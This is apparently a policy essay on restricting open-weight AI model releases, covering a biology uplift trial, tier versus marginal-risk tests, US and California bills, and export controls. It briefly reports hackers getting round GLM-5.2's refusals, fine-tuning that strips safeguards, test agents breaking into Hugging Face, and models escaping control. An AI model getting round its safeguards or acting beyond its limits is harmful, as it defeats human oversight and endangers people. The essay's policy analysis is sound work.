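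The participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions for the experiments. Together, the five tasks resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, a type that researchers use in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

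The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to be statistically significant.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

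The partial results favour AI slightly. In the AI group, 69% grew the cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is wide enough that AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

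For the three core tasks together, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of 1,000 novices succeeded without AI, about 87 would succeed with it by the central estimate, with an interval from about 45 to 155. A regulator could use the trial to argue against claims that these models increased novices' success tenfold, but not to show that they made no difference.

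Several observations help explain the small effect. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

The trial covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and they simplified some tasks. Someone working alone would have to obtain a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, and AI might or might not help with that. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies and had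 a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

The trial used only closed models, but without safety classifiers, which made them more like an open model than a normal commercial service is. Open models have since caught up with them in general ability. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5 scores above o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, three of the leading models available when the trial began. If Kimi K2.5's biological ability is also similar to theirs, the trial gives a rough idea of how much an open model of January 2026 could help a novice, but not of how much Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 could.

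The trial also used a control group with no access to AI, so it doesn't measure the effect of publishing one more open model. A trial that did would give one group the new open model and the other group the models already available, with their usual safeguards on. Running it with 2026 models would supply the most important evidence now missing for biology.

### Reports of misuse

The best-documented harm from open weights is still the abusive imagery people make with image models. A licensing tier based on compute or general ability would probably not cover those models.

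Early reports on the newer language models describe interest from criminals but no completed attacks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), published nine days after GLM-5.2's release, cites a consultant at GuidePoint Security who reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the model's refusals. Some had persuaded the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. The founder of Armadin, another security company, said the model could help attackers adapt to a network once they had broken in. Both men work for companies that benefit from concern about hacking, though AISI's tests support the general point about the model's ability.

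A shortage of confirmed misuse cases would be weak evidence that open-weight models are safe. OpenAI and other providers can find misuse of their hosted models in their own records, and OpenAI has published reports about it. Someone who runs GLM-5.2 on a private computer leaves no such record with its developer, Z.ai. Investigators may find the malicious code after an attack but have no way to tell whether a model wrote it, or which one. Published cases will therefore tend to involve closed models, even if criminals use open ones just as often.

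Defenders use the same open models. When agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, considers this overstated because hospitals cannot change their methods in a week, as ransomware gangs can. Most hospitals also lack engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack, as Hugging Face's can.

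## Does a tier-based restriction survive the marginal-risk argument?

A tier-based restriction survives the marginal-risk argument, but only until a comparable model is public. Tiers are based on a model's capability, whereas marginal risk is the risk that releasing the model would add. A dangerous model with no public equivalent usually warrants restriction on both grounds. Once a comparable model is public, withholding the new one prevents much less harm, even though its capability hasn't changed. The law therefore needs some way to lift the restriction, but if it does so too readily, developers will be able to cite each release to justify the next.

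The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft does not compare a model with those people can already download. A model that is high-concern only because it is near the frontier can leave the tier as better models appear, but the draft measures the frontier by the best systems anywhere, including closed ones. A model could therefore fall far enough behind closed systems to leave the tier and still be the most capable open model in the world.

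### Four cases

| Model | Tier rule | Marginal-risk test | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-tier, with no open equivalent | Restrict | Restrict if the added harm outweighs the lost benefits | Usually |
| High-tier, with an open equivalent | Restrict | Usually release | No, except for risks that grow with each additional model |
| High-tier, with an open equivalent likely within months | Restrict | Restrict until the equivalent appears, if the delay is worth its cost | Only until then |
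| Low-tier, with a dangerous specialised skill | Release | Restrict if no comparable tool is public and the added harm outweighs the lost benefits | No |

Suppose the benchmark on which Larkfield's model scored 83% measures hacking, and no model with published weights scores above 50%. The tier rule restricts the model because of its score. The marginal-risk test will probably support the restriction, because publishing the weights would give that level of hacking ability to people who could otherwise get it only from a provider that can watch for misuse.

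The tier test and the marginal-risk test can disagree even when no open equivalent exists. If a model is in the tier only because it is near the frontier, testers may find no dangerous capability that its release would spread. Some versions of the marginal-risk test are also very strict about what counts as added risk. According to Williams and colleagues, Meta's 2025 safety framework put a model in its "critical" class only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". A model that raised the chance of an attack from 1% to 3% might not qualify, because the attack could happen anyway, although the ordinary marginal-risk test would count the increase.

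If another company has already published a model that scores 83%, Larkfield's model stays in its tier, but refusing the permit prevents much less harm. Williams and colleagues mention similar reasoning in biology. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the risk added by another laboratory fairly low. But unlike people who download weights, those laboratories operate under strict oversight.

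Two open models might score the same on a biology test as released but very differently after a fine-tuning attack, particularly if only one developer had filtered its training data. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends judging an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning. A regulator should therefore put the two models through the same attack before comparing them.

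The comparison should also include modified versions of the existing model that are already public. According to the framework, ordinary users don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result. If someone has done this to the existing model, Larkfield's release adds less risk.

Releasing a model can add some risks even when a true equivalent is already available. Each additional model that might escape human control adds a chance of disaster. Williams and colleagues add that accidents, such as harmful health advice, become more common as more people use models with weak safeguards. For these risks, the marginal-risk test can still support the tier's restriction. For ordinary misuse, both the added risk and the added benefit are likely to be small, so the time and money spent on a permit application are a good reason to approve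 the release or not require a permit.

### Withholding weights for a few months

In the third case, no open equivalent exists yet but one will probably appear soon. The restriction then delays the danger. A simple estimate of its value is:

**Risk averted ≈ (r₁ − r₀) × m**

- **r₁** is the monthly chance of serious harm if the weights are public.
- **r₀** is the monthly chance if they are not, which is the baseline.
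- **m** is the number of months that withholding the weights lasts.

The following figures are invented. Suppose public weights carry a 0.6% monthly chance of serious harm, and another developer will publish an equivalent model in four months.

| Monthly baseline | Difference in monthly risk | Risk averted over four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 percentage points | About 2 percentage points |
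| 0.5% | 0.1 percentage points | About 0.4 percentage points |

Compounding the monthly chances exactly gives almost the same results, 1.98 and 0.39 points. The model and its tier are the same in both rows, but the restriction is worth about five times as much in the first.

This difference can change whether the regulator should restrict publication. If the harm would cost $10 billion, the restriction reduces the expected loss by $200 million with the low baseline and $40 million with the high one. If four months of earlier access would be worth $100 million to users, the regulator should withhold the weights in the first case and allow publication in the second, but a tier rule would require the same decision in both.

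The open-weight lag, which was four to seven months for hacking in mid-2026, helps to estimate m. If Larkfield's model equals the best closed model, an open equivalent may be about four to seven months away. If it is three months behind the best closed model, only one to four months may remain. The estimate also depends on developers whom the law can't reach. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warns that the risks will persist regardless of US policy if other countries able to build such models do not restrict them.

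After the four months, the equivalent model is public and the monthly risk is about 0.6% whether or not Larkfield releases its weights, so continuing to withhold them does little to reduce that risk. The Center's draft would still require the permit, because its agency would have no duty to relax a threshold that was no longer needed. Mowshowitz suggests that the agency should check in its yearly review whether each threshold is both adequate and necessary, which would at least require officials to consider relaxing it.

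### Dangerous models in a low tier

In the fourth case, unlike the others, the marginal-risk test is stricter than the tier. A small model trained on specialised data might provide help that no larger public model can. Its developer could publish it freely if the tier depended on computing power or general ability.

The Center's draft could miss a dangerous model below its compute threshold, because it initially treats any such system as low-concern and doesn't require a test that might show otherwise. Its fast-track form for narrow tools could also speed a dangerous specialised model in a higher tier through the process, if officials judged it by its intended purpose.

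NTIA warns that restrictions tied to specific benchmarks, or drawn without enough care, could miss some important risks, such as abusive images made with small models. It also reports an argument that restricting specific models trained on biological data could make biological weapons harder to develop. In 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that it knew of no published evaluation of the danger that biological design tools such as Evo or RFdiffusion might add. The lack of evidence at that time is little guide to the risks of newer tools.

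Toh and Jain propose assigning each model the higher of its compute and capability tiers, which would deal with this case if the capability tests covered specialised skills. Developers of small models would then have to run at least a brief test in fields such as virology. This would burden many harmless projects, so a law could limit the requirement to models trained on particular kinds of data.

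### Ten releases that each pass

Under a marginal-risk limit, small increases in risk can accumulate, which is known as the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator approves any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of serious harm. If ten developers apply one after another and each model adds 0.05 points, all ten pass, but together they add 0.5 points, five times the limit for a single model.

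If the regulator sets its limit as a percentage of existing risk, the permitted increase grows with each release. At 10% per release, ten releases multiply the total risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. This helps explain why *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk.

Tiers prevent some of the growth in total risk that a marginal-risk test allows. If risk rises because each model is slightly more capable than the one before, a model will eventually reach the tier's threshold and need a permit. A test that limits only the size of each increase has no such stopping point. But if ten models are equally capable, they all belong to the same tier, and the tier rule, like the marginal-risk test, doesn't add up their risks.

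*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that most mature safety-critical industries judge systems against criteria set in advance, with a stable baseline. An AI regulator could similarly allow no more than 0.3 points of added risk since a fixed year, a limit that six of the ten releases would reach. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that improving society's resilience could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. If better security removed 0.2 points, four more releases would fit within the limit.

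A regulator can't measure risk this precisely, so a numerical allowance would give a false impression of accuracy. The regulator could still assess each year whether models released since the fixed date have made a serious attack noticeably easier, and raise or lower the tier's threshold accordingly.

### The baseline in the FRONTIER Act

Legislators also choose a baseline when they define the risks a law covers. The FRONTIER Act sets baselines in two places, and they are hard to reconcile.

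The Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model gives if the public can get it in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The Act defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. It sets no minimum amount of compute, so even a small general-purpose open model qualifies. The exclusion therefore doesn't cover information whose only public source is an earlier open model. This makes the baseline for marginal risk close to a world without general-purpose AI.

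But for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, the Act covers only "assistance that is not publicly available". It has no rule for disregarding public assistance that comes from a foundation model. Anyone can download and use an open model, so its help is publicly available in the ordinary sense.

Suppose Larkfield trains a successor using more than 10²⁶ operations, which brings the new model under the Act. The model gives the same practical help with a pathogen as an open model published a year earlier, and no website or textbook offers anything similar. The exclusion for public information doesn't protect Larkfield, because the only other source is a foundation model. But Larkfield could argue that it doesn't need the exclusion, because the help is already publicly available and so never fell within the definition.

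Officials could answer that Larkfield's interpretation defeats the purpose of the exclusion. The drafters deliberately left foundation models out of the public sources, which would have little effect on weapons if the same models counted elsewhere in the definition. Larkfield could reply that Congress used "information" in one place and "assistance" in the other, and presumably meant different things. A model can go beyond supplying information by finding errors, answering follow-up questions or adapting a procedure to the available equipment.

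The officials' interpretation seems better to me than Larkfield's on purpose, but the text leaves real room for doubt.

 

Taken literally, "publicly available" would also include the help Larkfield's own model provides once its weights are published, so the release would not count as adding any risk. Congress is very unlikely to have intended that. The comparison must be with what the public could get before the release, and stating this in the bill would make it clearer.

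The problem doesn't arise for every kind of harm. The Act's provisions on models that evade control, or that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, don't depend on what is already public. A second model that can attack a network by itself therefore presents a catastrophic risk even if a similar one is public, provided that it could materially contribute to harm on the required scale. By contrast, a biology model trained only on narrow data is not a foundation model, so the Act doesn't regulate it, and the information it provides counts as coming from a public source if anyone can use it.

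Ignoring earlier open models makes sense for the Act's reports and assessments, which should show how much danger AI has added overall. It makes less sense for an emergency order that stops one release. If an equivalent model is already public, the order may burden the developer and protect hardly anyone. The bill uses the same definition for both purposes. Congress could keep it for reporting and separately require the Secretary to consider, before stopping a release, how much harm the order would prevent.

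### How California chose its baseline

The FRONTIER Act's exclusion closely matches the one in California's SB 53 (2025), which is already law. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, used different baselines as it moved through the legislature.

The version of the bill described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) came closest to a marginal-risk test. A model had a hazardous capability if it could enable a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Covered models were those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or expected to perform similarly. The test compared the model with a world without covered models, so a developer could not excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's covered model. The test also counted capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

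The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. That version generally covered only models above its compute and cost thresholds, so Kimi K2.5, which used far less compute, would have counted as an ordinary public source. As models below the thresholds improved, more information would have qualified for the exclusion without any change to the bill's wording.

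| Text | What it compares or excludes | Does an earlier open model count as a public source? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Harm much harder to cause without a covered model | Only if it is not a covered model |
| SB 1047, as passed | Information an ordinary person can get elsewhere | Only if it is not a covered model or a derivative of one |
| SB 53 | Information public in a similar form elsewhere | No, if it is a foundation model |
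| FRONTIER Act, exclusion | Information public in a similar form elsewhere | No, if it is a foundation model |
| FRONTIER Act, weapons provision | Assistance that is not publicly available | Unclear |

The LessWrong post *my takes on sb 1047* objects that the words "ordinary person" made the final exclusion narrower than many supporters claimed. A developer could be liable for repeating public information if only an expert could have found or understood it. This is a fair criticism of how people described the bill, but the narrower rule makes sense because a model may add little for a trained biologist and much more for a novice who could not have assembled the same material from journals. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act omit the words "ordinary person", so a developer could cite an obscure paper, but would still have to show that it presented the information in a substantially similar form.

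The wording of SB 1047's risk test also changed. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarised the bill as forbidding release if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" critical harm. The final text referred to an unreasonable risk that a model "will cause or materially enable" such harm. Replacing "can" with "will" moved the test from capability, which is what a tier describes, to something closer to marginal risk, because a developer had to judge what people were likely to do with the model.

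### Advocates' replies and critics' answers

Advocates of restrictions point out that a closed model in the baseline may pose only a temporary risk because its provider can quickly withdraw it, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes. A comparison made on the day of release may therefore understate the marginal risk.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hosted model's weak safeguards produce a 0.5% monthly chance of serious harm, and that publishing an equivalent open model would raise this to 0.6%. If nothing changes for a year, publication adds about 1.2 percentage points to the total risk. But if the provider repairs the hosted model after three months and the monthly chance falls to 0.1%, the year's total risk is about 2.4% without publication and still about 7.2% with it. Publication then adds about 4.8 points, four times the original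 estimate.

Critics can answer that this argument is much weaker once an equivalent open model exists, because the irreversible release has already happened. They are right about misuse, but this makes the decision about the first such model more important. A regulator should require better evidence for that release than for later ones.

Advocates also argue that delay gives society time to prepare. The Z.ai and Concordia AI framework includes a society's resilience in the threshold, so the same model may be acceptable in a society with good software security and careful screening of DNA orders but unacceptable in one without them. If a four-month delay allowed defenders to reduce the monthly risk after release from 0.6% to 0.4%, the delay would still lower risk after the equivalent model appeared.

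Critics reply that defenders need open models too, and might not use the extra time. According to the framework, local copies can indeed help defenders respond faster and depend less on a few providers. But defenders don't need everyone to have the weights at the same time. Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing it. A longer period of early access could preserve more of the defensive benefit, as long as hospitals and smaller organisations were included or got the resulting fixes.

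The case for caution is harder to assess when nobody understands what a frontier model can do. The framework cites evidence that larger models have a wider gap between what they do with safeguards and what they can do without them, so tests of a smaller open model may be a poor guide to a larger one. Advocates therefore argue against assuming that frontier models pose low marginal risk.

Critics can answer that most open models are not at the frontier. By the time an open model matches a closed one, researchers may have studied the closed one for several months. This is a good reason to limit any restriction on models placed in a tier only because they are new. It is less persuasive if researchers tested the closed model with its safeguards on, since those results don't show what people could do with unprotected weights.

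### Designs that combine the tests

The Z.ai and Concordia AI framework already combines a tier with marginal risk. It sorts models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after harmful modification, and the developer may publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer uses a staged or restricted release.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

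Scrutiny also depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them should go through standard evaluations. A model well below them needs only lighter measures.

This arrangement spares developers of most open models unnecessary work, but the closed frontier is an imperfect baseline. A model can be well below it and still be much more dangerous than any model people can already download. If the whole frontier becomes dangerous, the models that trail it may soon be dangerous too. The red zone provides some protection because its limits don't depend on other companies. Z.ai also has an interest in light rules for models behind the closed frontier, since it publishes such models itself.

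A second design would keep the permit requirement only until an equivalent model became public. This solves the problem in the third case, because the restriction ends when it stops preventing much harm. Several companies have adopted similar rules for their own safeguards. According to Williams and colleagues, as of October 2025 Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI had a similar provision, but OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

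Under such a rule, each release permanently loosens the conditions for the next. Williams and colleagues warn that it lets the least responsible company set the standard for the rest. Suppose a foreign developer publishes a model that scores 81% on the benchmark that put Larkfield in the high-concern tier. The regulator treats scores within three points as equivalent, so Larkfield may publish its model, which scores 83%. Other developers then qualify in turn with models at 86%, 89% and 92%. Each approval allows an increase of at most three points, but the best open model ends up 11 points above the foreign model.

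Under the rule, a company that wanted to publish could also benefit from a competitor's careless release, and would have an incentive to quietly encourage one abroad. Not counting unlawful and foreign releases would remove this incentive. But those releases affect the real baseline, so the regulator would sometimes restrict a model without preventing harm.

A better version would always compare new models with the one that first opened the tier, so that small differences could not accumulate. In the example, Larkfield's 83% would still qualify, but the model at 86% would need a permit. The regulator could download the earlier model, fine-tune it and the new model in the same way, and compare what they could do. Claims about a competitor's closed model are much harder to verify, because outsiders can't see all its safeguards and the developer may exaggerate its performance.

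The regulator could also adopt OpenAI's condition and require each new publisher to provide stronger protection than the existing open model has. For weights, this would mean safeguards that are harder to remove by fine-tuning. This is a modest requirement given current methods, but it would stop each developer from merely matching the protections of the weakest existing release.

Some capabilities might be dangerous enough to justify a ceiling that stays in place even after someone publishes an equivalent model. The ceiling would prevent less harm after that publication than before it, so keeping it needs a separate justification, such as the chance that each additional system could escape control. For other capabilities, restrictions could expire after six months unless the regulator found that no equivalent was public or that withholding the model would still prevent substantial harm.

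Larkfield would then have to wait if no public model came close to its own, though defenders could use the model in the meantime. At the six-month review, the regulator would compare Larkfield's model with the best open one after fine-tuning both. If they were equivalent and below the ceiling, Larkfield could publish. If not, the regulator would have to justify another six-month wait with current evidence, rather than the score that originally put the model in its tier.

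## Could a restriction on publication be enforced, and would it be lawful?

A US law could stop most American companies from publishing high-concern weights, because courts can reach their offices, money and staff. It could do much less about copies already in circulation, or about the foreign developers behind many of the strongest open models of 2026. It is unclear whether the Constitution would allow such a law. No court has decided whether model weights are speech, and both sides rely on cases from around 2000 about encryption software.

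### Penalties in the 2024 draft

Section 15 of the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft creates two levels of crime, which Mowshowitz summarises.

| Level | Acts covered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Felony | Ignoring an emergency order; training after a refusal; knowingly breaking a permit's conditions; knowingly making false statements in an application; fraudulently promising safety precautions | 10 to 25 years in prison |
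| Misdemeanour | Using or improving a frontier model without a permit; recklessly failing to meet requirements; knowingly filing an incomplete or misleading application; sabotaging a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny | Six months to a year, plus fines |

For most of the felonies, the government must prove that the person knew they were breaking the rules or openly defied an order, so Mowshowitz guesses that the long sentences are acceptable. He would also make sabotaging a benchmark a felony, since he considers it no better than lying on an application.

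The gap between the two levels gives a developer that intends to train regardless a reason not to apply, though one that would obey a refusal loses little by applying. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier examples, wants to train an improved version of its model and expects the agency to refuse. If it applies, is refused and trains anyway, the people responsible face at least 10 years. If it trains without applying, they face at most one. Mowshowitz dislikes this incentive and sees no reason for leniency towards someone who knows they are improving a frontier model without a permit, though merely using one seems different to him.

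The gap has some logic, because a developer that has been refused a permit knows that the government objects, whereas one that never applied may not have realised that its system was high-concern. But a company that knew it needed a permit doesn't have that excuse. Congress could make it a felony to knowingly train or publish a high-concern system without one, and keep the misdemeanour for ordinary users and honest mistakes. Congress should name publication explicitly, because the felony for defying a refusal, as Mowshowitz summarises it, concerns training. Otherwise, a prosecutor might have to argue that a developer who published after a refusal had broken the conditions of an earlier permit.

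### Seizing the weights

Under section 16, the President could declare an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security. The emergency could last up to a year, and any extension would need Congress's approval. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, stop work on frontier AI, require precautions, restrict access to hardware, impose a general moratorium and seize model weights. It could also take any other lawful action that the agency's head considered necessary against an imminent major security risk.

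Mowshowitz dislikes states of emergency but can't think of a better arrangement. He expects that a president who believed a system was about to cause a disaster would try to stop it with or without a statute, and he would rather the law provided for this openly.

Seizing the weights could be effective if officials acted before publication. Larkfield's weights would be on a few servers, which officials could locate from its permits. Officials could take over the machines, demand the passwords and delete the backups. An employee might have hidden a copy, but there would be few people to question.

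To enforce a restriction after publication, officials would have to find and erase every copy. If a million people had the file and officials erased 99.9% of the copies, 1,000 would be left, and people could make more from any one of them. The power to restrict publication is therefore useful only if the government learns of the danger before publication. The draft's monthly tests and separate permits would give it more warning than it would have under the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency orders also work best before release.

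Seizure could also be expensive, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and leading models are expensive to develop. According to the Center for AI Policy, the 2025 version of the draft provides compensation for innocent parties in an emergency. Compensation might make officials hesitate, but it would also give a developer less reason to hide a copy or rush to release the model before officials arrived.

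### Who is within reach

A restriction would be easiest to enforce against American developers. Few companies can train a high-concern system, and those that can need large data centres, which the draft would monitor. Companies also usually put their names on the models they publish.

The government could also enforce a restriction against hosting sites that operate in the United States. Federal law protects websites from most liability for what their users post, but that protection doesn't cover federal crimes, so Congress could make it an offence to knowingly distribute unlicensed weights. Hugging Face would presumably comply. The files could still spread through BitTorrent or foreign sites such as ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China.

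People who fine-tune or repost weights are much harder to police. The misdemeanour for using or improving a frontier model would apply to them, but a popular open model can have millions of downloads a month, and investigators would have to identify who had each copy. Because universities and companies are more likely to obey than anonymous users, the ban would stop many legitimate users but few dangerous ones. Prosecuting people who knowingly redistribute weights on a large scale would be a better use of limited resources than pursuing every downloader.

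The draft does little about developers abroad. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's review complained that the draft seemed to treat America as the only country with real computers. The commenter found only one provision on other countries, the deployment factor on places without adequate AI safety laws. That provision might keep an American model out of such a place but does nothing about models that come from there.

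### The Chinese open-weight developers

*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among the main Chinese suppliers of open-weight models. If the Center's draft had become law in 2024, Z.ai could still have published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from China, and Moonshot could still have published Kimi K3. American universities might have needed permits to use these models, but a ransomware gang in another country could still have downloaded them.

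A US-only rule can still prevent harm when an American developer wants to publish a model clearly more dangerous than any foreign open model. But foreign open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so the protection may not last long.

The US government has some power over foreign companies, but little over whether they publish model weights. It can add them to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods without a licence. By mid-October 2026 it had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over alleged distillation of other companies' models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The response had combined technical defences, procurement bans and support for American open models. Listing a developer such as Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American chips, but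 would not stop it from publishing weights.

China may impose limits of its own. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, banning the export of 14 and requiring a licence for the other 26 (ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)). Shivam reports that the draft covers some large AI models, based on criteria including 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, and a global top-10 ranking on relevant leaderboards. The controls would not cover access through an app or API.

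The effect on open weights depends largely on what counts as an export. The interim rules, which took effect immediately, require a company to register before it licenses a listed technology abroad. Publishing weights under an open licence might qualify, since foreigners can accept the terms, but ChinaTalk notes that the meaning of export is less clear for an AI model than for a physical product. The effect also depends on the choice of criteria. Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was far below the compute threshold, but a similarly efficient model could still qualify through its ranking. If Beijing adopted a broad version, it could stop releases that no US permit system could reach.

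### How advocates would deal with foreign releases

Advocates of restrictions have three main answers: control the chips, negotiate with other governments, and stop foreign developers from copying American models.

Chip controls don't require the foreign developer's cooperation. Citing the White House, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation says in an interview in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at such arrangements. It requires exporters to have a licence to supply chips to a data centre, or a linked group of them, that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)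 puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

This limit would slow the largest training runs much more than smaller ones. At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would need about seven months to repeat the estimated training of Kimi K2.5, but more than 10 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A company could also use Chinese chips or rent from several unconnected data centres. Fedasiuk expects the result to depend on enforcement. He adds that the department's lawyers concluded in the 2000s that it had no authority to license remote computing, so someone may challenge the rule in court.

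International agreements could reach developers that chip controls miss. An agreement among allies would stop a company from avoiding a US permit by moving to Europe. China is harder to bring in, but the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that any practical plan to slow AI development needs a policy towards China, and proposes using trade as leverage. Breaches of a deal that covered only publication would be easier to detect than breaches of a deal on training, because a government can hide a training run but not weights that have appeared online. However, the other side would notice a breach only after the weights were public.

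Better security would lengthen the time before foreign open models catch up, which would extend the useful life of a publication ban by the same amount. If someone steals the weights of a closed American model and posts them, the ban has achieved nothing. Distillation can also transfer some of a model's abilities without theft of the weights. Zhou reports that Anthropic described industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models in October 2026, and that it responded partly by stopping users from editing conversation histories, which makes it harder to extract the models' reasoning.

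### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended existing US export controls to model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted weights that the developer had published and closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the licence requirement depended partly on what people could already download.

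Because published weights were exempt, a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India, but not to post them online for anyone to download. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong essay, compares this to guarding a factory while the blueprints are online. It argues that the problem is effectively unsolvable, because nobody can control weights after publication and the constitutional protection of code makes it hard to intervene before then. The first reason is sound, but the second assumes that this protection covers model weights, which courts have yet to decide.

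The exemption was never tested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in a November 2026 rule on remote computing. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The supply of chips is an obvious one.

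The government has since used export controls against particular closed models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The government was concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards on hacking, which Anthropic called a narrow problem. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

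Anthropic could comply with the order because it hosted the models. If it had published the weights in May, the same order would have affected only its own service. An order forbidding publication in advance would have to treat posting a file online as an export to every country. The government took that position on encryption software in the 1990s, and two academics sued.

An agency that tried to build a whole permit system out of existing export law would also run into the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims power over a matter of great importance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that permits for AI models would need a new statute. The Center's draft addresses this by stating that Congress means to give the agency broad authority. That would help against a claim that the agency had exceeded its powers,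 but not against a First Amendment claim, because the First Amendment limits Congress as well.

### The charge of prior restraint

When the Center announced its bill, Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz replied that such critics object to every bill, and that he wished someone could tell him which bills would really fail in court. His complaint may be fair, but it doesn't address whether this bill is an unconstitutional prior restraint.

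A prior restraint stops people from publishing something, instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts presume these restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher write that the classic kind of restraint requires a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

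The government has occasionally won court orders blocking publication, at least initially. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A regulator trying to keep Larkfield's weights private would have a similar problem if another developer published an equivalent model while the case was in court.

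Licensing systems for speech get a somewhat different test. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a board that approved films, the Supreme Court required three safeguards:

- the censor must go to court or approve the film within a short, fixed time;
- the court must decide promptly;
- the censor must prove that the film is unprotected.

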